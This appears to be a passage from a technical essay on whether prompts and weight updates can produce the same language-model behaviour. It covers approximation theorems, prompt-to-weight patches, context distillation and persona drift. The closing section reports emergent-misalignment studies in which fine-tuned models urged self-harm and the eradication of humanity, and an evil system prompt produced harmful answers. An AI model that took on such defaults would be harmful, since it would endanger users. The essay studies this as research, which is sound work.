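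The models in such proofs usually have weights chosen for the purpose. In August 2026, Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed this restriction for a very simple model, a single softmax attention layer with random weights that nobody has trained. Their soft prompt works like a blurred lookup table. It stores n sample points xᵢ with their values yᵢ and makes the layer compute almost exactly

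f(x) ≈ Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, an established statistical method. It averages the stored values and gives more weight to samples near x. The parameter h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

Attention has the same form because it also divides exponentials by their sum. Hsu and Lai choose one prompt vector per sample so that its attention score reproduces the exponent (apart from a term that cancels) and its output reproduces yᵢ. If x consists of d numbers, each prompt vector must satisfy d + 2 linear equations. With random Gaussian weights and wide enough vectors, these equations have a solution with probability one. The layer also attends to the query, but adding a constant to all the prompt's scores makes the query's share of the attention negligible.

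The result holds for Hölder functions, whose values cannot change too abruptly between nearby points, on a compact smooth surface. In the smoothest case on a two-dimensional surface, the mean squared error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompt vectors, so halving the error takes about four times as many vectors. The bound on each vector's magnitude grows as √n. In experiments on a sphere, the constructed prompts performed almost exactly as well as the estimator itself. Training the layer's weights without any prompt left the error near 1, because a single attention head that receives only one token can compute only an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), whatever its weights. Part of the prompt's benefit came from having more tokens to attend to, since trained weights also did well with a frozen random prompt in one of the two versions tested.

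The random layer is untrained, so all the information about the function has to come from the prompt. A model can therefore be universal with soft prompts without having any relevant knowledge.

Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, put a neural network into the prompt instead of a table. A weight matrix of rank r is a sum of r products of two vectors:

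W = ũ₁u₁ᵀ + … + ũᵣuᵣᵀ

Therefore 2r prompt vectors can hold the matrix. A fixed seven-layer transformer takes the dot product of the input z with each uᵢ, scales the matching ũᵢ by the result and adds up the scaled vectors to get Wz. Between the emulated layers it applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each generated token is the output of one emulated layer. A three-layer network with full-rank 100 by 100 matrices would need 600 prompt vectors. LoRA stores its updates in a similar low-rank form, but an ordinary model has no built-in mechanism for reading such matrices from its prompt.

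Because ReLU networks can approximate smooth functions, these prompts can too. For twice-differentiable functions of two variables, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the prompt's length. But the explicit bound applies only to embedding vectors with at least 2,449 entries and prompts of at least about 2.1 million vectors. Nakada and colleagues replaced one activation function and could then approximate any continuous function of one variable, to any accuracy, with a prompt of 2,592 vectors. Such a prompt needs numbers with unlimited digits, because a fixed quantity of finite-precision numbers can encode only finitely many functions.

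| Fixed model | Prompt | Length or magnitude | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built program interpreter | Hard | Finite, but grows with the program | All computable functions |
| One attention head with chosen weights | Soft prefix | Grows as the permitted error shrinks | Continuous functions |
| One random attention layer | Soft | One vector per sample; magnitude can grow with the number of samples | Hölder functions on a compact smooth surface |
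| Purpose-built seven-layer transformer | Soft | Two vectors per unit of rank; a scale factor can grow exponentially with the emulated depth | ReLU networks, and through them smooth functions |

Nakada and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, using prompts with five worked examples. On three sets of math questions, accuracy was 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points higher with long examples than with short ones. This fits the theory, but longer solutions also show more of the reasoning, so the test is not evidence that these models emulate a network stored in the prompt.

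### Why the two families of theorems are compatible

Qiu and colleagues prove that there is a transformer that can be prompted to compute any computable function, using one prompt per function that works on every input. They can design the transformer first and make each prompt as long as its function requires. The counting argument proves that, for every transformer and every fixed prompt length, there is a task that no prompt of that length can solve. The two results are compatible because a 10,000-token prompt may solve a task that no 100-token prompt can.

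The simple count applies only to hard prompts. The corresponding limit for soft prompts depends on the assumption that very similar prompts produce similar outputs.

Yu and colleagues' incompleteness theorem is harder to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' result. They point out that Qiu and colleagues used a specially constructed transformer, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the theorem covers every transformer of the kind they study, including specially constructed ones. Their restriction to polynomial length doesn't seem to be enough either, since a program that stores the answers to a fixed set of queries needs only polynomial length.

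The remaining difference is in how attention works and what counts as the answer. Yu and colleagues use softmax attention with bounded scores, so a very long prompt dilutes the query. Qiu and colleagues use "hardmax" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, however small its lead and however many other tokens there are. Nakada and colleagues avoid dilution by using attention layers that add up contributions without dividing by a total. Qiu and colleagues also let the model write out its steps and then extract the answer, whereas Yu and colleagues require the output to be the answer itself.

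These idealizations are far from real hardware. Qiu and colleagues' proof guarantees only a gap on the order of 1/I⁵ between competing attention scores, where I is the total number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, that gap is about 10⁻¹⁵, while 16-bit numbers near 1 are at least several ten-thousandths apart. So their construction needs more bits of precision as the computation gets longer, though the number grows only logarithmically.

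In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied softmax transformers that cannot increase their precision in this way and proved that no single one can do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding eventually makes position codes repeat and reduces very small attention weights to zero.

Unlimited precision only partly solves the problem. If a transformer has L layers and receives n tokens, changing one token other than the last alters its output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. In arithmetic, changing a single digit can change the right answer, so for long enough inputs the model cannot keep a fixed margin between the scores of the right token and the highest-scoring wrong token. The theorem does not establish at what length an existing model would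 start to fail.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that an external memory, simple tools and a loop can overcome the limit. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they can construct an agent from finite-precision transformers that does the same computation. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program given as input. A single agent built to match one of these can compute any computable function when given the right program as text.

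### What this implies for a deployed model

None of these theorems proves that prompts can make a particular deployed language model compute arbitrary functions. Hsu and Lai come closest to covering a model that nobody designed for the purpose, but their model has one attention layer and needs a soft prompt. They leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks with feedforward layers.

Still, a deployed model can follow many written instructions, which could make it a partial interpreter. If it could carry out the machine's few kinds of instruction without mistakes, it could compute any function whose program and run fit into its context window. In practice, reliability is a limit. A model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 10,000-step run without error only about 37% of the time. External memory or a tool that executes code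 could extend its range, but the tool would then be doing part of the computing.

A deployed model also has knowledge that Qiu and colleagues' purpose-built transformer lacks. "Always answer in German" is a short program because the deployed model has already learned German. That transformer would need a prompt containing the vocabulary, the grammar and a procedure for answering questions.

However, the purpose-built interpreter executes every valid program, while training can make a deployed model refuse some instructions. The adversarially trained Llama model that resisted the text attack may be able to follow a lookup table. If it refuses to use a table of harmful answers, the prompt has not produced the behavior, even though the computation is trivial.

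## Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

A prompt and a weight update could be two forms of the same thing if, for every prompt, some other weights would give the same output without it. *Learning without training* provides the main theorem behind this idea, and the theorem's core takes only a few lines of algebra.

### How a patch replaces a prompt

Take one token of the query. When the model reads the query alone, the attention step passes a vector a to the feedforward network. With a prompt in front, it passes a + d instead. The shift d is everything that the prompt contributes to this token in this layer. The feedforward network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so with the prompt it computes

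W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

Without the prompt, the network receives only a, and the term Wd is missing. To restore it, we look for a matrix M that we can add to W so that (W + M)a = Wa + Wd. This requires Ma = Wd, and one solution is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying M by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa)/‖a‖², which equals Wd because aᵀa = ‖a‖².

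For a numerical check, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let a = (1, 1) and d = (2, 0).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Output with the prompt, W(a + d) | (5, 10) |
| Output without the prompt, Wa | (3, 4) |
| Missing term, Wd | (2, 6) |
| Patch M, with ‖a‖² = 2 | rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) |
| Patched matrix, W + M | rows (2, 3) and (6, 4) |
| Output of the patched matrix without the prompt, (W + M)a | (5, 10) |

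Every row of M is a multiple of a, so M has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA update can have. Many other matrices would also restore the missing term, but M has the lowest sum of squared entries. Adding M to W also doesn't change the output for any vector at right angles to a.

In a real transformer, the running vector that bypasses the feedforward network also lacks d, so the full theorem adds d to a bias, a fixed vector that the network adds to its output. The first layer's output then matches its output with the prompt. This gives the second layer the same input as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the prompt and with the patches agreed to about one part in a million.

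*Learning without training* also describes how the patch changes a little with each token added to the prompt. We can write these changes as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that trains weights. This is weak evidence that they resemble training, because any series of additions to a matrix can take that form, as the paper acknowledges. An experiment on linear regression gives better evidence. The implicit patches and fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions.

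### Patches for modern models

The original proof needs a bias, which models such as Gemma and Llama don't have. Goldwaser and colleagues found other places to put the correction. In a Gemma block, the two matrices that process the feedforward network's input each get a rank-one patch. The term d, which would have gone into the bias, goes into a vector that scales the network's output entry by entry. This works as long as no entry of that output is zero. In Llama and Falcon models, the network's last matrix gets a rank-one patch instead.

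Goldwaser and colleagues' general theorem requires that adjusting the network's first weights can compensate for any change in its input, and that adjusting its last weights can produce any desired change in its output. Most current designs meet both conditions, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feedforward networks. A design that normalized the output to a fixed scale would fail because no patch could produce a large enough correction, but they know of no real model built this way.

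They tested the method by asking Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model without the prompt produced the same token as the prompted model at every step. With 16-bit numbers, the two matched on 87.5% of tokens, because dividing by very small entries magnifies rounding errors. A more stable version of the patch raised the match to 100%.

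However, the researchers computed new patches for every token of the forecast. Each time, they ran the original model on the prompt and the text written so far, recorded its internal vectors, and worked out which weights would reproduce them. The patches can therefore describe a prompt's effect as a change of weights, but someone still has to run the prompt to compute them.

### Why one fixed patch is not exact

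The patch contains a, which differs from token to token. Suppose that a second token in the numerical example has a = (1, −1) and that the prompt shifts it by the same d = (2, 0). With the prompt, the output is W(3, −1) = (1, 8). But M(1, −1) = (0, 0), so the patched layer gives (−1, 2), the same output as with no prompt.

A different matrix, with rows (2, 0) and (6, 0), restores the missing term for both tokens but fails for a third token with a = (0, 1), where it adds nothing. In general, a matrix with n columns can fit n tokens whose vectors are linearly independent, and those n tokens determine it completely. A language model processes far more distinct vectors than its matrices have columns. In this small example, a bias of (2, 6) would work for every token because d is the same for all of them. In a real model, each token attends to the prompt differently, so d varies between tokens.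 *Learning without training* therefore suggests that no single fixed update can represent a context exactly in a general transformer.

There is an exception for models with linear attention, which use the raw attention scores without softmax. If the prompt's tokens have key vectors kᵢ (which determine the scores) and value vectors vᵢ (which attention blends), the prompt contributes

Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

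to a token with query vector q. The matrix in brackets depends only on the prompt, so the model could store it once and use it for every query. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) found no general way to put this information into the existing attention weights, but made the conversion exact by adding new bias terms. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) connects linear transformers with an older idea, fast weight programmers, in which one network outputs the weights of another. With softmax, the exponentials and the total by which attention divides them both depend on q, and the prompt's contribution no longer reduces to one matrix.

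For ordinary transformers, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, settle for an approximation. They run the model with and without an instruction on a few example queries and record aᵢ and dᵢ for each token. The average of the shifts gives a fixed vector to add. The matrix that fits all the tokens best, in the sense of least squares, is

M = (Σᵢ Wdᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

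For the first two tokens in the example above, this formula gives the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (6, 0). The method patches the model one layer at a time, and each patch accounts for the errors left by earlier patches.

Researchers usually make steering vectors by averaging shifts in this way too. The theorem says that steered activations almost surely differ from those any prompt could produce, which suggests that a condensed prompt also doesn't affect the model's internals in quite the same way as the original prompt. The results for Gemma 3 1B show how much this lowers performance in practice. The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

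| Task | With the prompt | Patched, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add three single-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up one of 32 entries in an invented dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The dictionary is the most interesting case because its entries were new to the model, so the patch had to store facts as well as an instruction. Accuracy on the 32 entries fell from 91% to 42.7% when the researchers worded the questions in ways they had not used when computing the patch. With a dictionary of only one or two entries, the same change did not reduce accuracy.

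### From weights back to a prompt

All these results start with a prompt and end with weights, and the reverse conversion does not always work.

Suppose that fine-tuning adds a matrix E to W. A token with vector a now produces Wa + Ea. To match this with W unchanged, a prompt would have to shift a by some d for which Wd = Ea. If W is invertible, then d = W⁻¹Ea, but there may be no text that makes the attention step produce that shift.

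No prompt can reproduce some weight updates. If E = 100W, the required shift is 100a, a hundred times the token's own vector. Attention averages value vectors, which have a maximum length in a model with fixed weights and normalized inputs. This limits the shift a prompt can cause in a layer, and a large enough multiple of W requires a shift beyond that limit. The same prompt also has to produce the right shift for every token of every query. In the earlier proof with two queries like "Paris?" and "Rome?", a prompt supplies the same vector for both, and no single vector gives both right answers.

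The conditions in Goldwaser and colleagues' theorem also suggest that prompts correspond to only some of the possible weight updates. Their patches can produce any desired change in a block's output, whether or not a prompt could have caused it.

This means the conversion theorem doesn't imply that every trained behavior has a prompt that produces it. Prompting might still be able to produce any text that fine-tuning can, because, as with steering, a prompt could lead to the same answer through different internal vectors.

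### Context distillation

Developers usually use training to get a fixed weight update that acts like a prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation for a prompt of fourteen conversations that showed an assistant being polite, helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would instead have taught the model to write text like the prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Always answer in German" becomes more likely to write that sentence, whereas the developer wants it to answer in German.

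Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, set out a general procedure:

1. Collect queries for the task. The model can generate them itself.
2. Put the prompt before each query and let the model answer. If it writes out its reasoning, keep only the final answer.
3. Train a copy of the model to give the same answer when it sees the query without the prompt.

The prompted model is the teacher and the copy is the student. They start with identical weights, so the student learns only from the difference in their inputs. In practice, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

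Snell and colleagues tried this with an 11-billion-weight model on ten language tasks. The teacher saw a description of the task and four examples, and the student saw only the input. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with reference answers. The student rose from 9.0 before training to 34.7 after it, while the teacher scored 43.4. The student therefore recovered about three quarters of the prompt's benefit, using an eleventh of the tokens.

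A student can also learn the wrong cue. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform a different task for each of several index numbers. When each number appeared only with its own kind of input, the student largely ignored the numbers. If the number called for a task that didn't suit the input, the student performed the task that did 61% of the time. After the researchers mixed the inputs, this rate fell to 16%.

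Later work changed whose text the student trains on. In the original method, the student practices continuing the teacher's answers, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student answer first, without the prompt. The prompted teacher then assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position of the student's answer, and training minimizes the average over positions of

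Σᵥ P_student(v) log [P_student(v) / P_teacher(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary (in practice, over the student's most probable tokens). The sum is zero when the two models agree and large when the student favors tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The table shows accuracy in percent on medical questions, using a system prompt that other researchers had optimized for the purpose.

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Original distillation | On-policy distillation |
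|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The students outscored the prompted model in every case. A perfect copy would only have matched it, so training must have done more than store the prompt. Practice on many medical questions may have made the students apply the instructions more consistently than the prompted model did. These scores don't show that training achieved something prompting could not, because a better prompt might have raised the original model's accuracy too.

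A distilled model may also combine several prompts. Snell and colleagues trained a student on more worked examples than the context window could hold, and performance kept improving. They did this by giving the teacher different examples at different times, so no single prompt that fits in the window contains all the examples the student learned from. Context distillation guarantees that a matching prompt exists only when the student accurately copies the teacher's behavior under a single prompt.

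### Weights written by another model

In November 2026, researchers began testing whether a language model can write such updates itself. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads and changes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the term to a blog post that MIT's computer science laboratory published on November 2. In the post's best-known example, a language model changed 131,072 of a Qwen model's 0.8 billion weights and raised the Qwen model's score on a set of math problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

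*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that such an edit may come from trial and error rather than an understanding of the weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers from earlier demonstrations of weight-space programming on language tasks and found that 99% of their weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. This suggests that a model writes weights by first working out an ordinary program and then expressing it as a network.

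*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) used the method to compare prompts with weights. Four frontier models, the editors, had access to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights. Each editor received sixteen examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or adding seven to a number. It had to change the small model's weights so that the model performed the task with no examples in the prompt. The editor could run the small model at most 50 times and could not compute gradients. It was given the exact format of the test queries, with "Input" before the query and "Output" after it, but the instructions did not mention in-context learning.

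The researchers used six tasks, with three sets of examples for each. Without examples or edits, the small model answered almost nothing correctly. The table gives mean accuracies in percent for the original format and for one that used "Q" and "A" instead. The rows for the editors include only the runs they finished.

| Method | Weights changed (median) | Original format | "Q" and "A" format |
|---|---|---|---|
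| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 0 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 88.5 | 13.4 |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.4 million | 90.4 | 31.1 |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 374,080 | 93.0 | 16.0 |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 545,664 | 92.6 | 12.8 |
| LoRA | 22 million | 87.9 | 59.6 |
| Context distillation | 494 million | 88.0 | 61.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 494 million | 86.5 | 56.0 |

In the original format, the edits did about as well as the prompt and as fine-tuning on the same examples. If we count unfinished runs as the editors left them, Opus 5.5 drops to 80.5%, below the fine-tuned models. The editors also used their own knowledge of the tasks, and many typed in extra word pairs. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the sixteen examples, Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for the fine-tuning methods.

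The collapse in the second format can be traced to how the edits detected queries. In most runs, the editor measured the average shift that the examples caused in the small model's internal vectors, much as Mazzawi and colleagues do, and wrote this shift into the weights. The sparsest edits used a few hidden units of the feedforward network that had been almost inactive. The editor gave each unit a detector for the query format and made it add the stored shift whenever the detector responded. These detectors responded strongly to the format even when the query belonged to a different task, and not at all to ordinary text, but they often failed to respond to queries in the "Q" and "A" format.

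The editors had optimized for the only format they knew about. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that four formats would count, its average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%, although accuracy in the original format fell from 93% to 84%. On five other formats it had not seen, its edits reached only 20.9%. The fine-tuned models scored 17.1% to 29.8% on those five, so the weakness is not limited to edits by a language model. The prompt reached 79.9%, but it had an advantage over the stored updates because the researchers rewrote its sixteen examples in each new format.

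Skianis and Likas also tested the rank-one formula from *Learning without training*, averaged over the sixteen examples and applied in a single layer. It scored 12.8%, though they note that a better implementation might do better. A rank-one change can sometimes reproduce much of an instruction's effect, however. On grade-school math problems, weight edits raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 40.8% to 59.1%, almost the same as the 59.0% it reached when prompted to reason step by step. One of these edits was a rank-one change to a single matrix, and it shifted the model's internal vectors in nearly the same direction as the instruction did. When the prompt contained sixteen worked examples instead, accuracy was higher, at 67.4%.

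Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) are less optimistic. On the 42 tasks in *WeightBench*, frontier models could read small networks and write working control programs as weights, but could not yet repair language models. The tasks in Skianis and Likas's main experiment were easier in one important respect, because the small model could already do them with examples in its prompt. Their success shows that an editor can turn a prompt's effect into weights, but it is not evidence about behaviors that prompts cannot produce.

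A few edits did not resemble a rewritten prompt. When the task was to count the letters in a word, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.7% with sixteen examples in the prompt and 100% after an edit by Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini had computed the length of every token in the vocabulary, stored these numbers in the token vectors and used an attention head to add them up. The resulting shift in the model's internal vectors had almost nothing in common with the shift that the examples caused. The edited model's behavior might be one that training can produce and prompting can't, but Skianis and Likas tested only prompts made of examples, not one that states the task in words.

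## The case that training adds defaults and not new behaviors

The letter-counting edit by Gemini 4 Argon may have given a small model an ability that no prompt could. On the third view, such cases are exceptions at most. The view has two parts. The first is that training makes behavior persist where prompts do not, and the second is that training does nothing more. Context distillation fits both by design, but for other kinds of training each part needs its own evidence.

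### The argument from definition

The claim about persistence has a short proof:

1. If the weights are fixed, the model's probabilities depend only on the text it receives.
2. A conversation without the prompt p therefore gives f_θ(x), exactly as it did before anyone wrote p.
3. A behavior that has to appear in every conversation has to appear in those without p. No prompt can bring this about unless the model already behaved that way.
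4. A weight update replaces f_θ(x) with f_θ'(x), so it can.

The argument is valid but proves little, because the words "in every conversation" rule out prompts by definition. The same argument applies even to a habit as simple as answering in German.

A deployer can get around this by inserting the same system prompt p before every conversation. Because p is fixed, f_θ(p + x) depends only on x, just as f_θ'(x) does. If the answers match, a user can't tell which one a product uses.

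The two products still differ in who controls the behavior and how much computation it takes, but neither difference affects what a prompt can make the model do. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets its trained habits but not the deployer's system prompt. The model also has to process the prompt in every conversation. A 2,000-token prompt adds two billion tokens of input over a million conversations, although a provider can save computation by storing and reusing the prompt's vectors.

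A third difference might. A system prompt is one piece of text among others, and later text can contradict it or simply outgrow it. Let h be the conversation so far. A perfect imitation of the trained model requires

f_θ(p + h + x) ≈ f_θ'(h + x)

for every h that users might produce, not just an empty one. Suppose that a prompt matches the trained model on the first turn but not on the fiftieth. Whether it reaches the behavior then depends on whether the fiftieth turn is among the queries in question. Definitions can't settle how often this happens.

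### Trained personas and prompted personas

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested what later text can override. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. Each persona began as a list of about ten first-person statements. Another model answered questions with this list in its system prompt, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer those answers to the ones it gave without the list. They then trained it on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself.

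To test the result, they added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 ordinary prompts and used a classifier to predict the persona from each answer. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often dropped it and sounded like a standard assistant. Steering vectors preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. The trained models kept their personas best on average.

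The argument from definition predicts this. An instruction to stop role-playing cancels the system prompt, and the model returns to its default. After training, the persona is the default, so there is no role to drop. The prompted models arguably just followed the new instruction. The experiment shows that a trained persona survives such an instruction, but prompting had produced the personas well enough before the instruction was added. All three models also have fewer than ten billion weights, and a larger model might follow its system prompt more reliably.

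In a second test, trained personas were more robust after both stages of training than after only the first. The original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and a trained version then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 0.66 to 0.84 for models with only the first stage of training and 0.86 to 0.95 for those with both. Maiya and colleagues did not include prompted models in this test.

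A judge model found the trained version's answers more coherent than the prompted version's in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The paper attributes Gemma's result to its tendency to exaggerate less when prompted. Some of the gap between the trained and prompted versions may therefore come from exaggeration, which a better prompt might reduce.

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* describes a default that training produced indirectly. The researchers had another language model generate 1,000 everyday scenarios for depression and 1,000 for paranoia, each with four possible reactions. They then trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B to output only the number of a depressed or paranoid reaction. Although this training didn't involve writing gloomy sentences, the depressed Llama's most likely continuations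 of "I feel" were "tired", "sad" and "nothing", while a version trained on healthy choices gave "grateful" a probability of 40%. The paranoid Llama assigned 89% of its probability to threatening readings of ambiguous situations, compared with 18% for the healthy version.

The change was also fairly specific to depression. On questionnaires, the depressed Qwen gave symptomatic answers with a probability of 0.88 for depression and 0.26 for paranoia. For a control version trained to choose negative reactions that fit no particular disorder, the probabilities were 0.82 and 0.66.

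The comparison with prompting is much weaker. When told to "act paranoid", the original Qwen added disclaimers that the fine-tuned versions left out, but the paper doesn't report how often. A stronger prompt could have forbidden disclaimers or included several hundred of the same scenarios with the paranoid choice marked. Without such a test, the disclaimers show only that a two-word instruction did not override the assistant's usual way of responding.

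### How prompted behavior fades in long conversations

A system prompt that works on the first turn may have less effect later. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned characters such as HAL 9000 and a vampire to seven models and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all declined, and faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when users interviewed the character. The conversations stayed well within the models' context windows, so the system prompt remained in context throughout.

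As the conversations went on, the models' answers to personality questions became less like the character's and more like the same model's default answers without a persona. The personas also made models more willing to answer harmful requests at first, but this effect shrank over time. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) used 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each and likewise found that sarcastic and cold styles regressed toward the provider's default.

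Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Judge models rated the symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four turns. They also tried several ways of reminding the model of its role. The last column shows how much the reminders slowed the decline after turn 8, when they could first take effect.

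| Intervention | Score after turn 4 | Score after turn 28 | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona prompt, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| New instruction aimed at the observed drift, up to five times | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The researchers removed each reminder after one reply, so the results don't show what repeating the prompt on every turn would achieve. Scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals in which the full prompt reappeared and fell by 5.2 over the others, although the others include the steep early decline. Some of the fall may also come from changes of topic, because the judges saw only four messages at a time and a student who has stopped talking about lost homework has fewer symptoms to show.

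Dilution could explain the fading, since the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text. The model's own earlier replies may add to the fading, because each reply in the default voice is another example to continue from. However, *DIAL* (2026) suggests that something besides the instruction's growing distance contributes. Its method, also called DIAL, steers the model at every token, so the steering doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. It still scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked alone. A version trained on long contexts held up better. Its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49, while the ordinary version scored 0.75 at turn 10.

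A related method, DIAL-LoRA, fine-tunes the model to respond to a line of text that names the desired attribute. When the line appeared only in the first turn, the effect disappeared from the second turn on, even after training on long contexts. So a behavior trained into the weights can still fade, as the effect of an ordinary instruction can, if it depends on a cue in the text.

Some researchers found less drift. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the token probabilities of three open models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for goal-consistent behavior. The divergence settled around a stable level instead of growing, and reminders lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. But their synthetic task lasted only eight turns, and divergence from GPT-4.1 also includes differences unrelated to drift. *Quantifying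 Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models kept track of key facts and instructions through a very long, noisy conversation.

These results are compatible with fading personas if models can still retrieve an instruction that no longer shapes their behavior. Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that models described their persona consistently when asked about it directly but expressed it less and less in free conversation. Testing whether a model can recall a stored fact would not detect this decline.

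### Emergent misalignment as a changed default

Narrow training can change a default far outside the subject of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount the original discovery of emergent misalignment, which dates from early 2025. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, now an old model, on nothing but insecure code. It then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity, all in response to questions unrelated to programming. Nothing in these questions asked for harmful answers, so the change was in the default. (Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a cue from the training data appears, which is closer to a backdoor.)

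Later researchers produced the effect with other data, such as bad medical advice, and on many other models. The original dataset does not appear to have the strongest effect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on it and asked them the eight questions from the original work. The average share of misaligned answers was 0.00, although a broader set of tests found an increase in discriminatory answers.

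One popular explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens an evil persona that the model had already learned from human writing. This would fit the third view, because a prompt can also call up a persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by producing harmful behavior in the same four models in three ways: fine-tuning on insecure code, a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and eight examples of evil answers before the query. A judge rated how evil the answers to 2,000 user prompts were, from 0 to 100. For each prompt, the researchers also measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. The table shows averages over the four models.

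| Method | Mean evilness | Correlation between distance and evilness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | +0.43 |

After fine-tuning, models behaved worst on prompts that resembled the training data and better on prompts further away. The evil prompt produced no consistent pattern, and correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is predictable generalization from the training data rather than a switch to an evil persona. They used the layer with the best correlation for each model, which makes the link between similarity and bad behavior look somewhat stronger, but they also found the link in many other layers.

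The first column is at least as important for the question of reach, because it shows that a single system prompt produced more evil answers than the fine-tuning did. Harmful answers in general were therefore not a new behavior. But the prompt did not reproduce how the fine-tuned model's harmful answers were distributed across queries. A more specific prompt, such as one that asks for malice mainly in technical or advisory answers, might have come closer, but the researchers didn't try to match the distribution. Their result shows that fine-tuning and this particular prompt have different effects, but leaves open whether another prompt could do what the fine-tuning did.

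Li and colleagues also found that the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when they rewrote datasets in a different format but kept their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code.

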